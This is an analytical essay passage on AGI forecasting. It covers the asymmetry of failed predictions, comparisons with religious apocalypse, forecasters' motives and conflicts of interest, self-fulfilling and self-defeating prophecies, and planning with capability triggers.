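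Until AGI arrives, the only predicted dates that can fail are those that were too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would come in 2150 may be wrong by more than a century, but nobody will know until it comes. The long list of failed dates that critics cite would therefore contain only premature forecasts even if most people had always predicted dates that were too late. Forecasts of test scores can be checked in both directions, because a forecast score of 32% can turn out too high or too low within a year or two, and these forecasts have mostly been too low.

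### Wrong in both directions

The record does not support correcting forecasts by simply adding a few years. A reader in 1970 who distrusted the founders and doubled their estimates would still have expected AGI too soon. But a reader in early 2025 who discounted forecasts of AI progress as hype would have been less accurate than one who believed them. FutureSearch found a similar reversal among prominent AGI forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier up to 2025, several moved them later during that year, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

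Deutsch's followers would expect this of forecasts that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Shannon made a similar point in 1963, when he said that nobody can foresee the "great and sudden mutations" of science, though he also thought technical prophecies were usually too conservative because people extend a straight line where growth is exponential.

Good forecasters also err in both directions. If their medians are sound, they will be too early half the time and too late the other half. Errors count against forecasters when they are large compared with the uncertainty the forecasters admitted. Simon, Minsky and Musk gave no range, Good's range was too narrow, and superforecasters who gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance had almost ruled it out. The 421 people who foresaw the FrontierMath score did better, but they were predicting only one year ahead, and the score was already rising.

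Over longer periods the errors have been very large. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon and Newell had predicted, while AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in less than a tenth of the time that surveyed researchers expected. If a forecaster in December 2026 gives a median estimate of ten years for AGI and allows for a fourfold error either way, the range runs from mid-2029 to 2066. That is more useful than McCarthy's five to 500 years, but an eighteen-year-old would learn from it only that AGI might arrive before they finish university or shortly before they retire.

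## Prophecy as a charge about motives and effects

A predicted date for AGI can help raise money, frighten voters or change a student's plans even if it is wrong by decades. Many critics therefore ask who publishes the dates and what people do once they believe them. Their complaint differs from Popper's and Deutsch's because it would apply even if somebody could calculate the date correctly.

### The comparison with religion

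Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) found the same three elements in popular books on robotics and AI. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world, where they could bring back the dead as simulations.

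God's plan guarantees this outcome in the ancient texts, while evolution and the exponential growth of computing guarantee it in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that such writers "slide out God" and put cosmic laws of science in his place. This part of the comparison matters most for dates, because Popper used "historicism" to mean belief in a law that fixes where history is going. A clear example is Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture supposedly must grow exponentially.

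Most of the LEAP panel's forecasts are not prophecies in this sense. An expert who thinks AGI is likely this century is not relying on a law of history, and need not want to escape the body or expect a better world. Geraci's comparison fits the writers he studied much better than it fits forecasters who expect a machine to do office work.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, uses Japan to show that other stories about robots are possible. In Shinto, objects as well as people can have spiritual power, and priests often performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. Culture evidently affects what people hope machines will do for them, but it has little bearing on when machines will be able to do it. Geraci mostly sets that question aside because he is interested in the influence of these beliefs, whether or not they are accurate.

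In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci points out that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true and asks why anyone should believe the latest one. He accepts that measured progress in computing is better evidence than a vision in the night, but doubts that exponential growth can continue for long. Writing in about 2018, he noted that Kurzweil was leading a team at Google that suggested quick replies to emails, which seemed a long way from godlike machines. He was right about that, but about eight years later language models were proving famous theorems.

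Geraci's argument from failed apocalypses relies on a base rate, and like Davidson's it depends on the choice of reference class. AGI looks hopeless if it is grouped with prophecies of the end of the world, but much more likely if it is grouped with the ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. Anyone who groups it with the prophecies has to explain why its resemblance to religion matters more than the working machines the field has built.

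Other writers apply the comparison to the companies. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that technology leaders' beliefs about how history ends (their eschatology) affect how they develop AI behind closed doors. That influence could be a problem even if AGI arrived when they expected.

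### A belief that attracts money

In *Are you feeling it?*, an October 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory. He conceded that the comparison is imperfect and that researchers have achieved astonishing things. His main complaint about predicted dates is that they "come and go with a shrug". When GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they pushed back their predictions instead of doubting that AGI would arrive. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking, told Heaven about People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that every death was a kind of suicide.

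People who postponed AGI after a disappointing model changed their forecasts in the direction of the evidence, whereas the members of People Unlimited kept their belief intact. Postponement is more suspicious when the predicted arrival of AGI always stays the same distance away. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year off, because if AGI were further away a company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were closer there would be no point.

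If company leaders chose dates for this reason, the dates would keep receding. Amodei's did between 2023 and 2025, but Hassabis's stayed close to the end of the decade. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book in the 2000s, has kept his at 2028. The executive's rule may therefore describe some leaders, but not all.

Predicted dates for AGI can also attract investors and public money. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy, told Heaven that companies gain from a race with no agreed finish line, because each can claim that it will get there first. In *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of those trying to build it. They cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

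Warnings may be as useful to companies as promises. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls human extinction by AI a story imposed by the industry. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. O'Sullivan (2025) objects in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who call superintelligence inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe.

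These critics may be right about the effects, but their charge of salesmanship becomes hard to test if they count every statement as evidence for it. If they treat both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as selling, they need to say what a sincere executive would do differently.

One possible answer to doubts about a forecaster's motives is for the forecaster to give something up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman thought poorly of that estimate. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he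 meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right. His colleagues' agreement adds less than it seems to, because companies that aim to build AGI tend to attract people who already think it is close.

### How much a motive should count

A speaker's motive can make a claim less informative, though it does not make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. A chief executive who needs investors would probably announce that it is near whether or not it is, say with a probability of 95% if it is and 80% if it is not. The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the listener should raise the estimate from 30% to 34%. If the speaker instead had nothing to gain, and would say the same thing with a probability of 80% if AGI is near and 20% if it is not, the listener should raise the estimate to 63%.

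In either case, the listener should not move towards a later date. An executive's early prediction would be evidence that AGI is far off only if executives were more likely to make such predictions when AGI was far off than when it was near.

Speakers with a stake in a prediction may also know things that others don't. Forecasters who dismissed Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem as corporate talk did worse than those who gave it some weight. Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve even more weight. Google DeepMind gains from looking fast, so its October 2026 report of no significant speed-up seems more credible than a boast would have been. Its motive still isn't entirely clear, because a company may also want to avoid the scrutiny that faster progress brings.

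Critics have interests too. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at a health-care start-up, told Heaven that money spent on AGI was a missed opportunity to solve practical problems. His company would presumably benefit if some of that money went to health care. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* came out in April 2026, received dozens of press requests that September after a round of alarming statements about AI. Neither fact is a reason to think the critic is wrong, and the same standard should apply to Hassabis.

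A conflict of interest matters more when the interested party also controls the evidence. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

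Véliz objects to more than conflicts of interest. She called predictions "veiled commands" in *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Warburton. To tell people that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is to tell them not to study computer science. Predictions often do work as commands, but they can still be accurate, just as a weather forecast can be accurate even though it leads people to take umbrellas. People may also read different commands into the same AGI date. "AGI by 2029" might lead an investor to buy shares and a regulator to stop the work.

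Véliz's practical advice is more useful. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) suggests asking who benefits from a prediction, what data it comes from and whether the number was made up. Jensen Huang, who sells the chips, declared that AGI had arrived but didn't define it, so the last two questions can't be answered for his claim. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 does much better. Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities, described each method, listed possible reasons why their earlier model had failed and asked readers for corrections.

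They want a pause, and an early date helps their case. But a reader who suspects them of exaggerating can replace METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration with its lower one and see how the date changes. When someone announces only a date, readers can't check it this way and can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Popper had a similar idea, the "Oedipus effect", which covers any influence of a prediction on the event predicted, including an influence that prevents it. The name comes from the myth in which an oracle predicts that Oedipus will kill his father and marry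 his mother, and he does both because he leaves home to avoid doing so.

Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily, and the whole chip industry made that pace a target, because any company that fell behind would lose to its competitors. Sarma and colleagues report that Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predicted dates for AGI could work the same way, with investors, chipmakers and power companies using them to decide when to be ready.

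But unlike a bank failure, AGI won't happen simply because people believe it will. Geraci reports that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of nanotechnology, and that lobbying by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. Nobody has yet uploaded a mind, despite the extra funding.

The rounded version of Cotra's calculation needed 38 doublings in 30 years, so investors who doubled spending on the largest training run would bring the date forward by about nine months. To bring it forward by ten years through spending alone, they would have to spend several thousand times as much. If AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, extra money might achieve even less.

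The effect of forecasts on spending also makes investment harder to use as evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider investment one of the more reliable signs of progress because investors risk their own money. But if they invested because they had read forecasts of an early date, a forecaster who cites their spending to support an early date is partly relying on other forecasts.

The closest parallel to Oedipus is with people who tried to prevent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that AGI would probably kill everyone. According to MIT Technology Review, he is credited with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first big backers. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who most fear AGI have done as much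 as anyone to speed up the industry.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts, but forecasters may claim this too easily. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When food production rose instead, he suggested that his predictions might have helped bring about the solution, as *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* recounts. But Ehrlich had ruled out that possibility when he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

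A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publication. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability of *p* attracts enough investment to raise the chance to

0.2 + 0.5*p*.

Publishing 20% makes the true chance 30%, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 40% makes the chance 40%, and the forecast is right.

Governments can react to a forecast in a way that makes any single published figure wrong. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving by a given date is 70% if development continues, but governments will halt development, and reduce the chance to 10%, if the published figure is above 50%. Any figure above 50% is then too high, and any other figure is too low. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional figures, 70% without a halt and 10% with one, which remain correct whatever governments do.

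This is the best defence of the AI Futures Project's proviso, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues published the date partly to persuade people to slow down, so they hope the condition will fail. Stating the condition in advance puts them in a better position than Ehrlich, but only if readers can tell when it has failed.

The calls of autumn 2026 to pace AI development show how difficult that could be. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a Superhuman AI Researcher would otherwise arrive in September 2027, two such waits would delay it until early 2028. The forecast would then have either failed or merely lapsed, depending on whether four to six months counts as a "substantial" delay. The authors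 could settle this now by saying how long a delay must be to count.

### Planning without a date

According to Books.ie's description of *Prophecy*, Véliz argues that a free society needs "not more prediction, but better preparation". Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view, though they think more favourably of forecasting. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. A government can ask which plausible futures it is least ready for, instead of when AGI will arrive.

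Some plans can respond to events as they happen. A government could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits whenever joblessness among office workers passes a set level. The law would work equally well in 2029 or 2049, and would cost little if AGI never came. Other measures must be in place before the event they guard against. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it would be too late for a company to improve its security after the theft.

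For such cases Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, which are observable signs that a government should act or reconsider its assumptions. They suggest AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Both need a more exact definition. METR's record 80% time horizon in May 2026 was about three hours. Applying Redwood Research's factor of 20 for software tasks that are easy to check gives about 60 hours, or a week and a half of work. The software trigger could therefore be close on one set of tasks and far away on another. The automated share of AI research is even harder for outsiders to observe, because companies hold the data.

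A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If preparations take *L* months, the time horizon doubles every *d* months, and the dangerous level is *X* hours, the government should act when the horizon reaches

*X*/2^(*L*/*d*).

If the dangerous level is 2,000 hours and preparations take two years, the government should act at about 186 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or at 31 hours if it is four months. A planner who uses triggers doesn't need to know the date of AGI, but still needs to estimate how fast AI is improving and at what level it becomes dangerous. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be too little time to wait for evidence before acting. A government that can't tell which doubling time is right could set the trigger at 31 hours and accept that it may prepare more than a year too soon.
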